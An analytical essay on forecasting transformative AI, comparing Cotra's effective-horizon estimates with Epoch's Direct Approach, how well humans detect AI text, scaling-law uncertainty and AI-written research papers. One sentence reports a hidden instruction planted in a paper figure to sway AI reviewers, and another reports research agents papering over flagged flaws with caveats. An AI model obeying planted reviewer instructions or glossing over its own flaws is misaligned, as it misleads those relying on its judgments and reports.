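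In her 2022 update, Cotra wrote that her earlier median for the effective horizon had been several subjective hours, mainly because she expected a transformative model to need a humanlike ability to learn new skills. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that developers could train this ability with less compute than she had thought, but she had changed her view of whether the first transformative models would need it.

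She originally pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research and engineering. Coding models could do this after training on short horizons, even if they learned inefficiently and worked only on problems similar to their training data. The faster research would then produce models that learned better. This lowered her estimates of both the horizon and the model size, and helped bring her median date forward from about 2050 to about 2040.

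One reader objected that AI research depends on compute as well as labor, so automating the labor might not speed it up much. If so, the first models to automate AI research might not be transformative, and Cotra's original reason for expecting a long horizon would again be somewhat persuasive.

In 2026, Cotra developed the argument in Planned Obsolescence that long projects divide into shorter parts. She observed that people can seldom divide an hour of debugging among several workers, but can nearly always divide a project that takes years. If all large projects could be divided this way, agents that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size. An 80-hour piece is 288,000 seconds, so *H* would be within Cotra's medium range even if feedback came only at the end of each piece.

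She doubted that this would fully work, because workers also benefit from understanding the whole project. Splitting a six-month project into parts that workers could do without that understanding might itself take two months. Two months of full-time work is about 1.2 million seconds, just inside her long-horizon range.

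## How much text do real judges need?

The default value of *s*, the slowdown factor for human judges, comes from a poll of Epoch's staff. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment that could replace the poll.

Volunteers would read a text by either a person or a language model, pressing a key to reveal each word. They would stop once they were 90% sure of the source and label the text "human-written" or "artificial". The experimenters would reward them for stopping early and for being right about 90% of the time, so nobody would gain by guessing at the first word or by reading until certain. After the volunteers had practiced, the experimenters would estimate *s* by dividing the average amount they read by the amount an ideal judge would need, which follows from the KL divergence. Repeating this with several models would show whether *s* is constant, as Barnett and Besiroglu predicted.

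Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. One difficulty is estimating how well the ideal judge would have done. Liu pointed out that this judge has to know how likely a person is to write any phrase, including ones such as "technically fork" that may appear nowhere in the corpus. The experimenters could use the model's reducible loss instead, but any error in the irreducible loss would then carry over to *s*. If the true reducible loss is 0.05, an error of 0.01 changes *s* by a fifth.

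Liu suggested asking people to tell two language models apart, or the same model at two levels of randomness, because both sets of probabilities would then be known exactly. In one version, players pay a little play money to see each further character and bet everything once they are confident enough. This would show how well people weigh evidence. But people might do worse at this game than at telling a model's writing from a person's, because they have read human writing all their lives and have no experience comparing randomness settings.

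### Experiments that come close

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), raters read excerpts that grew longer in steps and guessed the source at each step. They took longer to settle on "machine" than on "human". The Direct Approach needs the slowdown for model-written text, so an average over human and model text would be too low.

The experiment also compared different ways of choosing words from a model's probabilities. One method chose only among the 40 most likely tokens at each point. The text that people found hardest to recognize as machine-written was the easiest for software to recognize. The same model, with the same pretraining loss, can therefore have several values of *s*, depending on how its words are chosen.

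*RoFT* (2020) used passages that could switch from human to machine writing partway through. People read one sentence at a time and marked where they thought the switch came. Among those who passed an attention check, 15.8% of answers were exactly right, and the average answer came about two sentences after the switch. Two sentences are perhaps 50 tokens, but answers that came too early pull the average down, so it doesn't measure how much machine text readers needed.

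A much larger follow-up, *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), confirmed that people find text from bigger models harder to detect and that incentives affect how well they detect it. The judges also improved with practice. These results support Barnett and Besiroglu's plan to pay their volunteers and let them practice first. But none of the three studies compared people with an ideal judge, so none measured *s*.

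### An estimate from a chat game

Liu estimated *s* from "Human or Not?", a 2023 online game. Players chatted for two minutes, with each side usually sending four or five short messages, and then guessed whether the other side was a person or a bot. They guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time.

By Liu's count, each side wrote about 30 to 50 tokens. Liu treated 60% accuracy as odds of 6 to 4 and 70% as odds of 7 to 3, whose logarithms are 0.41 and 0.85. Spread over the conversation, that is about 0.01 to 0.03 per token. The original scaling law gives a model trained with GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP a reducible loss of 0.14, which is the evidence per token available to an ideal judge. Dividing one by the other gives an *s* between 5 and 14, compared with a median of 53 in the poll. (Without rounding, the upper end is 17.)

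The step from accuracy to evidence is mistaken, however. A player who is right 60% of the time gets evidence that points the wrong way in many conversations, and this cancels part of the rest. The average evidence is therefore smaller than the logarithm of the odds. If the evidence consists of many small, independent pieces, a judge who notices only a fraction 1/*s* of it has an accuracy of about

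$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{nD}{2s}}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *D* is the evidence per token available to the ideal judge, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. An accuracy of 60% requires average evidence of 0.13, and 70% requires 0.55. With Liu's other figures unchanged, *s* is between 8 and 55, so the game is consistent with the poll's median after all. The corrected scaling constants of 2024 lower GPT-4's reducible loss from 0.14 to about 0.08, which changes the range to between 5 and 33.

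The table applies the formula to texts of different lengths, with *D* set to 0.14. The last two columns use the poll's median and 85th percentile.

| Tokens read | Ideal judge | *s* = 10 | *s* = 53 | *s* = 290 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 70% | 59% | 54% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 80% | 64% | 56% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 99.6% | 87% | 69% |
| 5,600 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 99.7% | 88% |

On short texts, small differences in accuracy correspond to large differences in *s*. After 40 tokens, a judge with *s* = 10 is right only 11 percentage points more often than one with *s* = 53. A short game therefore gives little more than the order of magnitude of *s*.

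The game helps decide between the two explanations of the slowdown, underreaction and inattention. When time ran out, players had to guess, however unsure they were. Someone who underreacts to every piece of evidence would still lean toward the right side as often as an ideal judge, who would have been right about 95% of the time. The players did far worse, so they must have missed or misread most of the evidence.

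Liu's other assumptions are harder to check. Some of the bots used models from AI21 and Cohere whose training compute was unknown. If those models were weaker than GPT-4, an ideal judge would have caught them sooner and *s* would be higher. Players could also ask questions that bots find difficult, which may have given them more evidence per token than reading would. The figure of 0.14 describes how well a model predicts internet text, which can differ greatly from how closely a bot resembles a person in a chat.

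### Which judges?

Most people are poor at recognizing machine text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants tried to tell self-descriptions written by people from ones written by AI, and were right 50% to 52% of the time. Untrained readers could not tell GPT-3's writing from human writing, and training raised their accuracy only to about 55%. Readers judging poems were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and rated the AI's poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

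Knowing the subject does not seem to help much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study of 63 university lecturers who read excerpts resembling German academic theses. They recognized 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. In another study, with only eight participants, experienced peer reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery had difficulty telling AI-written abstracts from real ones.

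Experience with language models helps far more. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also cites a study in which people who used these models for writing every day identified AI-written nonfiction with high accuracy and could point to specific clues in the text. These daily users are closer to the trained expert Barnett and Besiroglu had in mind.

The choice of judge could change *s* by more than a factor of ten. For GPT-3, the original scaling law gives a reducible loss of about 0.31. If the readers who reached 55% accuracy after training had judged 100-token texts, their *s* would be about 1,000. If a daily user correctly judged 95% of 1,000-token articles by a model with a reducible loss of 0.14, their *s* would be about 26. The text lengths and the 95% are only illustrations, but the gap between the two values of *s* shows why a poor result from ordinary readers is weak evidence about expert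 judges.

Even the best human judges can also be expected to fall short of the ideal judge, which needs an accurate probability for each token. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) found that people estimate these probabilities worse than models do. A human judge can make up for this only by noticing text so improbable that it is hard to miss, such as an argument that contradicts itself.

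### How detection improves with length

Unless a judge's guesses are no better than chance, or worse, more text should help. The theory is simplest for software that gives each token a score and averages the scores. The average becomes steadier as the text gets longer, so the program can distinguish smaller differences between human and machine writing. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) uses this to work out the minimum length at which a detector can meet a given standard. If the properties of the scores don't change with length, the condition is

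$$n \geq \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{z_{\alpha}\sigma_0 + z_{\beta}\sigma_1}{\mu_1 - \mu_0}\right)^2$$

Human and machine text have average scores per token of *μ*₀ and *μ*₁, with spreads *σ*₀ and *σ*₁. The values of *z* depend on how many errors one will accept, and *ρ* reduces the effective number of tokens because neighboring tokens don't provide independent evidence. Halving the gap between the averages quadruples the text needed. This agrees with the Direct Approach, because halving the distance between two bell curves of equal width cuts the KL divergence between them to a quarter.

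In one of the study's cases, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human texts would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine texts, 5.5 times the 200 tokens it had. At 200 tokens, it would catch only about 28% if human and machine scores vary equally. An ideal judge could meet the same standard with about 22 tokens at a reducible loss of 0.14. Software can therefore have a slowdown of its own, which is about 50 in this example. This matches the poll's median by coincidence, since the 0.14 is Liu's figure for GPT-4 and may not apply to the texts in this study.

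*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that the texts a different detector misjudged were also shorter on average. The AI texts it missed averaged 177 words, compared with 243 for those it caught. The human texts it wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it cleared. But short texts may also differ from long ones in subject or style, so length alone may not explain the errors. Testing the detector on the same texts cut to different lengths would better isolate the effect of length.

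Longer texts do not help a judge who has the wrong idea of how people write. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a test in which seven widely used detectors were run on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Of these essays, 89 were flagged as AI-generated by at least one detector, and 18 by all seven. If a judge treats plain vocabulary as a sign of AI, each further page by a person with a plain vocabulary makes the judge more confident in the wrong answer, so no value of *s* describes such a judge.

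### Why detection rates do not give *s*

Calculating *s* requires comparing the judge's performance with the KL divergence between the human's text and the text the judge reads. Most detection studies use chat models, whose KL divergence from human text is unknown.

A chat model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it further to solve problems, write code and be helpful. When publishing Anthropic's loss record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) pointed out that the pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. But the second stage strongly affects the text readers see. It can make a model easier to recognize by giving it a uniform, polite style, or harder to recognize if the model learns to adopt a convincing persona. A better base model could therefore become a chat model that people recognize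 sooner.

In extreme cases, a model's loss can be a poor guide to its ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagined a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to words containing Z. An ideal judge would know that a text was human at the first Z, but would only slowly come to suspect that a text without one was the model's. A human reader might never notice the missing letter. The formula would give this model a k-performance of zero, although its writing could fool most people for many pages.

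The formula also assumes that *s* is the same for every model. The *Automatic Detection* study gives one reason to doubt this, since changing only how the program picked words had opposite effects on how well people and software detected its text. The kinds of mistakes models make may also change as they improve. People easily see the broken grammar and repetition of weak models, but a strong model's remaining faults may be small shifts in word frequency that only software can detect. In that case *s* would rise as models improve, and an estimate from GPT-4 would be too low for a model that can almost write a scientific paper. *s* could instead fall if the last faults to disappear were errors of reasoning, which experts are good at finding.

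*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) describes an early attempt to connect human judgments directly to loss. Researchers had people rate the realism of sentences from several small language models, fitted a curve to the ratings, and extended it to human-written text. They concluded that human writing corresponds to a perplexity of 12, or a loss of about 2.5. The paper rejects this result because the best of the models was a small network of an older type, so the curve had to extend far beyond the data.

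### What the 2026 loss record adds

Until recently, outsiders could only estimate the losses of leading models from scaling laws. In November 2026, OpenAI released log-perplexity measurements for its models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use such measurements to agree on common safety limits. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity is cross-entropy loss, so the measurements can go into the formula for the ideal judge without conversion.

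In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 base models on the same sample of code from OpenAI's codebase, which OpenAI had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

These figures put an upper limit on how much code an ideal judge would have needed to identify an older model. Loss on the fitted line fell by about 0.12 from February to November 2026. A model's average loss cannot be lower than the true entropy of the text, so a model at the February level must have had a reducible loss of at least 0.12. An ideal judge could therefore have identified it within about 20 tokens of code on average. This limit does not depend on an estimate of the irreducible loss.

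The newest models have no such limit, because nobody knows how much further their loss can fall. The ideal judge needs 23 tokens if a model's reducible loss on the code is 0.1, and 230 if it is 0.01. With a slowdown of 53, these become about 1,200 tokens, well below the length of an average scientific paper, and about 12,200 tokens, more than twice that length. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's own post lists this unknown floor among the challenges of using loss as a limit.

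Future measurements will narrow the range for today's models. If loss falls by another 0.156 in the next year, a model at the November level must have a reducible loss of at least that much, and an ideal judge could identify it within 15 tokens. If the decline soon levels off, the floor may be close, or developers may have run out of ways to improve their models. The reducible loss allowed in the paper-length case, 0.022, equals less than two months of progress at the recent rate, so a small error in the estimated floor would affect whether a model counted as having reached the target.

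We cannot get the missing floor from the original scaling law. It gives GPT-4 a reducible loss of 0.14, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If we start from 0.14 and subtract the fall of 0.12 since February, the remaining 0.02 would require roughly 300,000 times GPT-4's compute by the original formula, far more than OpenAI can have used. Either code must have a different reducible loss from the web text behind the formula, or better algorithms and training data must have caused most of the fall.

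The measurements are also uncertain. OpenAI acknowledged that the sample of code was small. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, starting with GPT-4o, which would distort comparisons with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That change cannot explain the acceleration in 2026. Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artifact of the measurement, and argued that a test on code could exaggerate recent progress because newer models train on more code.

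In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested whether the choice of text matters, using the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models. Their losses on web text, code and a third mixture of data were strongly correlated, so a model that predicts code well usually predicts prose well too. This makes Ord's second objection less serious. But the correlation does not show that a fall in loss of 0.12 on code corresponds to the same fall on scientific papers, or what the floor is for either. The correlations between individual datasets were also sometimes weaker.

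Ivanov's results also confirm that a base model's loss is a poor guide to the finished model's ability. Among models with the same loss, scores on a broad index of AI ability rose by about 6.9 points a year, roughly half as fast as the best downloadable models improved overall. These gains came from later training and from letting models reason for longer before answering, neither of which affects the base model's loss.

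For scientific research, the Direct Approach would need the reducible loss on papers that experts wrote after the model's training data ended. OpenAI's record contains no such figure. If AI wrote part of the company's code, the record also does not measure how far the models are from human programmers.

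## Would text that passes for an expert's show that AI is transformative?

The required text length, *k*, works as a threshold for transformative AI only if a model that writes like an expert also has the expert's ability. Barnett and Besiroglu state this premise as "indistinguishability implies competence" and point out that Alan Turing's 1950 Imitation Game also depends on it. Barnett argues that if a model were worse than an expert at some part of the work, a judge could look for that weakness and use it to tell the two apart. A model that no judge can tell from an expert therefore has no such weakness. Competence does not imply indistinguishability, since a superhuman Go program can play in a way that no human would.

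Barnett's argument is strongest for a perfect copy, but the Direct Approach requires much less. In the paper-length case, with *k* = 5,600 and a slowdown factor of 53, the model's text is allowed to contain 0.0218 nats of evidence per token that a model wrote it, or 122 nats over the whole paper. From that evidence, an ideal judge could reach odds of 10^53 to 1 that the paper came from the model. The human judge misses nearly all of the evidence, including any flaws that make the research worse.

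Barnett and Besiroglu called the choice of *k* "extremely speculative" and suggested practicing on games. A forecaster would calculate how much compute a model should need to pass for a good player of tic-tac-toe, chess or Go, then compare that with the compute developers needed. Programs such as AlphaZero became superhuman without copying people, so the comparison would also show how much an estimate based on imitation overstates the compute required.

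### The floor of the scaling law

The calculation treats the irreducible loss *E* as the entropy of human text. A reader of Barnett's post objected that *E* is only the loss that one kind of model, trained in one way on one collection of text, would approach with unlimited scale, and that another design could approach a different loss. Barnett agreed, but replied that this limit should equal the entropy if the family of models is flexible enough, since entropy can be defined as the limit that ever more capable models approach. He conceded that the loss of real models would probably stay above the entropy, partly because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

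The concession damages the estimate more than Barnett's reply suggests. If the floor is above the true entropy, no amount of compute is enough when the required text is long enough, so the estimate is not an upper bound.

Nobody can measure *E* separately, either. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* notes that it comes out of the same fit as the other four constants, and cites the old joke that four free parameters are enough to fit an elephant. Liu explains why more data cannot fully settle the matter. The digits of π after the hundredth decimal place look random, so a model that does not recognize them will have a loss of about 2.3 per digit. Their true entropy is zero, because a model that recognizes them can predict every one. Human text may likewise contain patterns that no model has yet found.

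The same reader asked why a low loss should indicate human-level reasoning when people are worse than language models at predicting tokens. Barnett answered that the method tests whether people can recognize a model's long outputs and does not compare people with models at prediction.

### Science and the text it produces

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their constants to web text, but the threshold concerns scientific papers. Barnett accepted that the constants for papers could differ and said he had no better data. Another reader argued that developers have probably already trained on most of the papers they can get, so additional text will have less and less to do with science. That text could lower the average loss without making the model a better scientist.

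Suppose papers make up 1% of the text on which developers measure loss. A model with a reducible loss of 0.02 on everything else and 0.2 on papers averages 0.0218, exactly what the paper-length case allows. But on papers alone, a human judge with a slowdown of 53 would need only about 610 tokens to identify the model, a ninth of an average paper.

Important papers also differ from earlier ones, so the formula might reward a model for coherently restating what is already known. The *Review* asks whether the "language" in the ergodic assumption includes texts nobody has written yet, which no model can train on. Barnett thought the objection was good. He replied that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long texts, and that GPT-3.5 could already write original poems after learning to predict existing writing. Poems are weak evidence about discovery, though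 mathematics has since provided much stronger evidence. Another reader proposed the more direct test of giving a model only what Newton knew before he found his laws of motion and seeing whether it arrives at equivalent ones.

Most sciences also require experiments, and a judge who sees only the text has trouble telling a real result from an invented one. Suppose a paper reports a measurement that could plausibly have come out anywhere between 4 and 5. If a model invents values with the right probabilities, it matches the human distribution perfectly and gives the judge no evidence that the result is invented. A judge who repeated the measurement could detect the invention, but we couldn't calculate from the model's loss how much text that judge would need.

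Barnett largely accepted this objection too. He said he mainly wanted to predict when language models could reason as well as people over long texts, and he questioned the assumption that transformative AI would follow. He suggested combining his estimate with researcher Tom Davidson's broader model of AI's effects. This answers the objection by narrowing the method's claim, because the compute estimate becomes a bound for good reasoning instead of transformative AI.

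### What an average can hide

A single wrong token can ruin a proof but barely change an average over thousands of tokens. A model might write 5,600-token papers exactly as an expert would, except at a few decisive steps where the argument needs either a plus or a minus sign. If the expert always picks the right sign and the model guesses, each guess adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the paper's total evidence for telling the two apart.

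| Guesses per paper | Added loss per token | Share of the permitted loss | Chance that every sign is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00012 | 0.6% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 6% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 57% | 1 in 10^30 |

The model could guess the sign at 176 steps in every paper and still meet the standard. To guarantee through the loss alone that 90% of its papers had every sign right, developers would have to hold the total evidence per paper to 0.105, about 1,160 times less than the paper-length case permits. By the original scaling law, that would take about 10^20 times as much compute. These figures describe the worst case. Much of a real model's reducible loss probably comes from harmless differences in wording, and the model may learn to get the decisive steps right long before it matches the expert's wording.

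Barnett's argument for the premise suggests the reply that a wrong sign is a weakness a judge can exploit. A referee who checks every step would catch the model at its first bad guess. But such a referee needs far less text than a slowdown factor of 53 implies. *k* would then still be a sensible standard for the model, but the formula would greatly overstate how close the model was to meeting it.

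### AI-written papers under review

Liu proposed treating peer review as a Turing test that an AI passes when its papers pass review. Peer review only loosely resembles a Turing test, because reviewers decide whether a paper is good enough and usually do not ask who wrote it.

In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe submitting three papers by their system, The AI Scientist, to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The system came up with the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the text, while people picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from AI, but not which. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference,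 and the team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. Three average human papers would have earned about two workshop acceptances rather than one, but with so few papers the difference could easily be luck.

Main conferences have accepted papers that involved more human help. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a paper by a system called Zochi. Its developer, Intology, reported that the paper was accepted at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a paper that ALIFE 2026 accepted as a main conference talk after researchers had thoroughly checked and edited it. The researchers regarded the system as a tool and themselves as the authors.

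Other projects used AI reviewers. The agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) chose their own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers favorable or borderline for a workshop, below the standard of a main conference, and low in novelty. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that 72.1% of its system's papers met the acceptance standard of a tool called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. That result is hard to interpret because Kirgis and colleagues found this tool the most lenient of those they tried. It recommended accepting early drafts of papers that human experts later rejected. Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a published paper that hid such an instruction in a figure, in tiny type matching the background.

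Even human peer review is a noisy test. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the ones accepted. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) cites an estimate of $15 for each AI Scientist paper and concludes that producing thousands of plausible-looking papers is now affordable.

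Kirgis and colleagues therefore chose judges who knew the questions unusually well. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of AI usage and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

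The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their scientific judgment was poor. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". When AI reviews pointed out basic flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on one of the questions with different software, failed in much the same ways.

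Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The team planned to repeat the test with newer models. The rejected papers are at least consistent with the premise, because they were also poor imitations. Both exceeded the page limit. One had no figures in its main text and cited 16 works, while the human version had 15 figures there and cited 52 works.

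### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics suits the Direct Approach better than most fields, because a proof needs no laboratory and a reader can check it from the text. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions*, noting that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August, OpenAI announced in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that an internal version of its Astra model had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing open problems. The tokens needed to find all ten results would have cost about $2,000.

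On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, so the danger in the table above is real. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Retraction Watch quotes Alex Townsend, a Cornell mathematician, as expecting more errors. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but some revisions only clarified a statement or updated a citation.

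TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI published results on roughly one in eleven. A low success rate matters less here than at a conference, because OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts and mathematicians can check each proof.

These results are strong evidence against the worry that language models can only restate what is known. But they don't test *k*, because everyone knew that a model had written the manuscripts, and OpenAI released them for their mathematics, whether or not they read like a human's.

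### Has AI reached the threshold?

Models may still fall short of an expert over the length of a paper. The evidence for this includes the grades from Kirgis and colleagues' experts, the AI Scientist team's verdict on its own papers, and the ability of people who use language models daily to recognize AI-written nonfiction. Liu calculated that, with a slowdown factor of 10, GPT-4 could write only about 170 tokens before a judge could tell its text from a human's, which is shorter than many abstracts. There is no comparable figure for the newest models because their reducible loss is unknown. Nobody seems to have run the blind test on whole papers that would settle the question.

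Models may also have reached the threshold without transforming the economy. Barnett's doubts about the step from good reasoning to transformative AI make this plausible. If one acceptance at a main conference is enough, Zochi reached the threshold in 2025. But people helped, and a single acceptance is weak evidence of how reliably a system does good research. A lack of economic change would not immediately refute the premise, because transformative AI is defined by what its *wide* use would do.

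Finally, models may have acquired research ability in ways other than imitation. The mathematics results are the best evidence for this. Developers now reward models for correct answers even when the wording is unlike a person's, and Ivanov found that models with the same pretraining loss kept getting more capable. In that case, the Direct Approach's estimate could be a valid upper bound but far too high to be a useful forecast.

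How loose the bound is depends on *k*. If *k* is the length of one average paper, the corrected scaling constants give 4 × 10^28 FLOP, about 2,000 times GPT-4's estimated training compute. That figure assumes 2022 algorithms. If efficiency has tripled every year since, a model trained in 2026 would need about 25 times GPT-4's compute, which a leading developer could plausibly have used. The mathematics results would then have arrived roughly when the paper-length estimate implied. If *k* is 21,000 tokens, the same calculation gives about 37,000 times GPT-4's compute, far more than any developer can have used. By that standard, the bound is very loose for mathematics. Machine-learning research may be different, since the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could run the experiments but could not yet choose the right ones.

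## How much does uncertainty about each length widen the estimates?

The elasticity of compute measures how strongly a compute estimate depends on a length. It is the number of orders of magnitude by which the estimate rises when the length increases tenfold.

The elasticity is 1 for *H*, because Cotra's formula multiplies by *H*, and 6.5 for *k* with the original scaling constants. The table shows the estimates when each length is a tenth of its central value and ten times it, with everything else fixed. The central *H* is the average of Cotra's three ranges on a logarithmic scale, weighted by her probabilities.

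| Length, relative to the central value | *H* | Compute, Biological Anchors (FLOP) | *k* in tokens | Compute, Direct Approach (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 31 minutes | 10^34 | 2,100 | 5 × 10^27 |
| Central | 5.2 hours | 10^35 | 21,000 | 1.5 × 10^34 |
| Ten times | 2.2 days | 10^36 | 210,000 | 5 × 10^40 |

The estimates in the *H* column differ by a factor of 100 from top to bottom, and those for *k* by a factor of 10^13. The Direct Approach estimate is roughly 250 times GPT-4's estimated training compute at 2,100 tokens, about the length of a magazine article, and rises at 210,000 tokens, a long book, to nearly Cotra's median for all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons. A 42% error in *k* changes the estimate as much as a tenfold error in *H*.

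### How sure the forecasters were of each length

A length that the forecaster knows well adds little uncertainty to the compute estimate, even if the estimate depends steeply on it. To compare the two methods, we can multiply the standard deviation of each length, in orders of magnitude, by the elasticity of the estimate with respect to that length.

Cotra gave her three ranges weights of 20%, 30% and 15%, or 31%, 46% and 23% once we leave out the other anchors. The centers of the ranges, as powers of ten, are 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5, and their weighted average is 4.27. Each range covers three orders of magnitude evenly, so the variance within it is 3²/12, or 0.75. The total variance is

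$$0.75 + 0.31(1.5-4.27)^2 + 0.46(4.5-4.27)^2 + 0.23(7.5-4.27)^2 \approx 5.5$$

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 2.4 orders of magnitude. Since the elasticity is 1, *H* adds the same amount to the uncertainty about compute. The swapped weights in Epoch AI's summary give the same figure. About 86% of the variance comes from not knowing which range is right. Settling that question would reduce the standard deviation to 0.9 orders of magnitude.

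For the Direct Approach, Epoch AI published an 80% interval for *k* and the 15th and 85th percentiles for *s*. An 80% interval of a bell curve is 2 × 1.28 standard deviations wide, and the distance between the 15th and 85th percentiles is 2 × 1.04, so

$$\sigma_k = \frac{\log_{10}(222{,}000/2{,}000)}{2 \times 1.28} \approx 0.80, \quad \sigma_s = \frac{\log_{10}(290/9.84)}{2 \times 1.04} \approx 0.71$$

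Compute depends on the ratio *k*/*s*. If the errors in the two are independent, their variances add, and the uncertainty about compute is

$$6.5 \times \sqrt{0.80^2 + 0.71^2} \approx 6.5 \times 1.07 \approx 7\ \text{orders of magnitude}$$

*k* accounts for about 56% of this variance and *s* for about 44%. Epoch's staff were much surer of *k* than Cotra was of *H*, with a standard deviation of 0.8 orders of magnitude against her 2.4. But uncertainty about *k* alone gives the compute estimate a standard deviation of 5.2 orders of magnitude, more than twice what *H* contributes. To reduce that to 2.4, Epoch would have to narrow its 80% interval for *k* from a factor of 111 to a factor of about 8.

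The combined uncertainty of 7 orders of magnitude assumes that guesses for *k* and *s* are independent. But someone who thinks human judges miss a great deal might also require a longer text to compensate. High guesses for *k* would then tend to go with high guesses for *s*, and the errors would partly cancel. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the combined uncertainty to about 5 orders of magnitude. Epoch published only the averaged distributions, which do not show whether its staff reasoned this way.

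Barnett's own estimate was less uncertain than the polled distribution. He considered 10^40 FLOP a hard upper bound, but a bell curve with a median of 1.5 × 10^34 and a standard deviation of 7 orders of magnitude gives about a 20% probability to larger amounts.

### Other sources of spread

In Biological Anchors, model size may add as much uncertainty as *H*. A model ten times as large takes 63 times as much compute in Cotra's formula, so the elasticity for model size is 1.8.

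In discussing her genome anchor, she mentioned allowing for a model up to about three orders of magnitude larger or smaller than a brain. If we read this as a 95% range, the standard deviation is 1.5 orders of magnitude of model size, or 2.7 orders of magnitude of compute after applying the elasticity. Combining this with the uncertainty from *H* gives about 3.6.

The exponents of the scaling law in the Direct Approach are also uncertain. The elasticity of *k* is 1/*α* + 1/*β*, so smaller exponents make it larger. Epoch AI's interactive model gives each exponent a standard deviation of 0.05. With the polled medians for *k* and *s*, lowering both exponents by 0.05 raises the elasticity to 7.8 and the compute estimate to about 10^41 FLOP. Raising both by 0.05 lowers the elasticity to 5.6 and the estimate to about 4 × 10^29 FLOP. If the errors in the exponents are independent, they contribute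 roughly 4 orders of magnitude of uncertainty, which raises the total from 7 to 8 when combined in quadrature.

A forecaster who relied on the published scaling paper would have underestimated this uncertainty. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and the original team had probably done fewer than 500. The error that made the fitting program stop too early had also narrowed the intervals, because the program hardly moved from its starting point each time the team refitted resampled data.

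The corrected exponents are 0.3478 and 0.3658, each with a standard error of 0.02. They lower the elasticity to about 5.6 (2.88 + 2.73), so a text ten times as long takes about 400,000 times as much compute, instead of three million times. The contribution of *k* and *s* falls from 7 orders of magnitude to 6. The correction therefore lowers the estimate by more than it narrows its range.

The elasticity also depends on which training runs are included. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs in which large models were trained on very little text, because the formula fits them badly. According to Convergence Analysis, including them raises *β* to about 0.45, which would lower the elasticity to 5.1.

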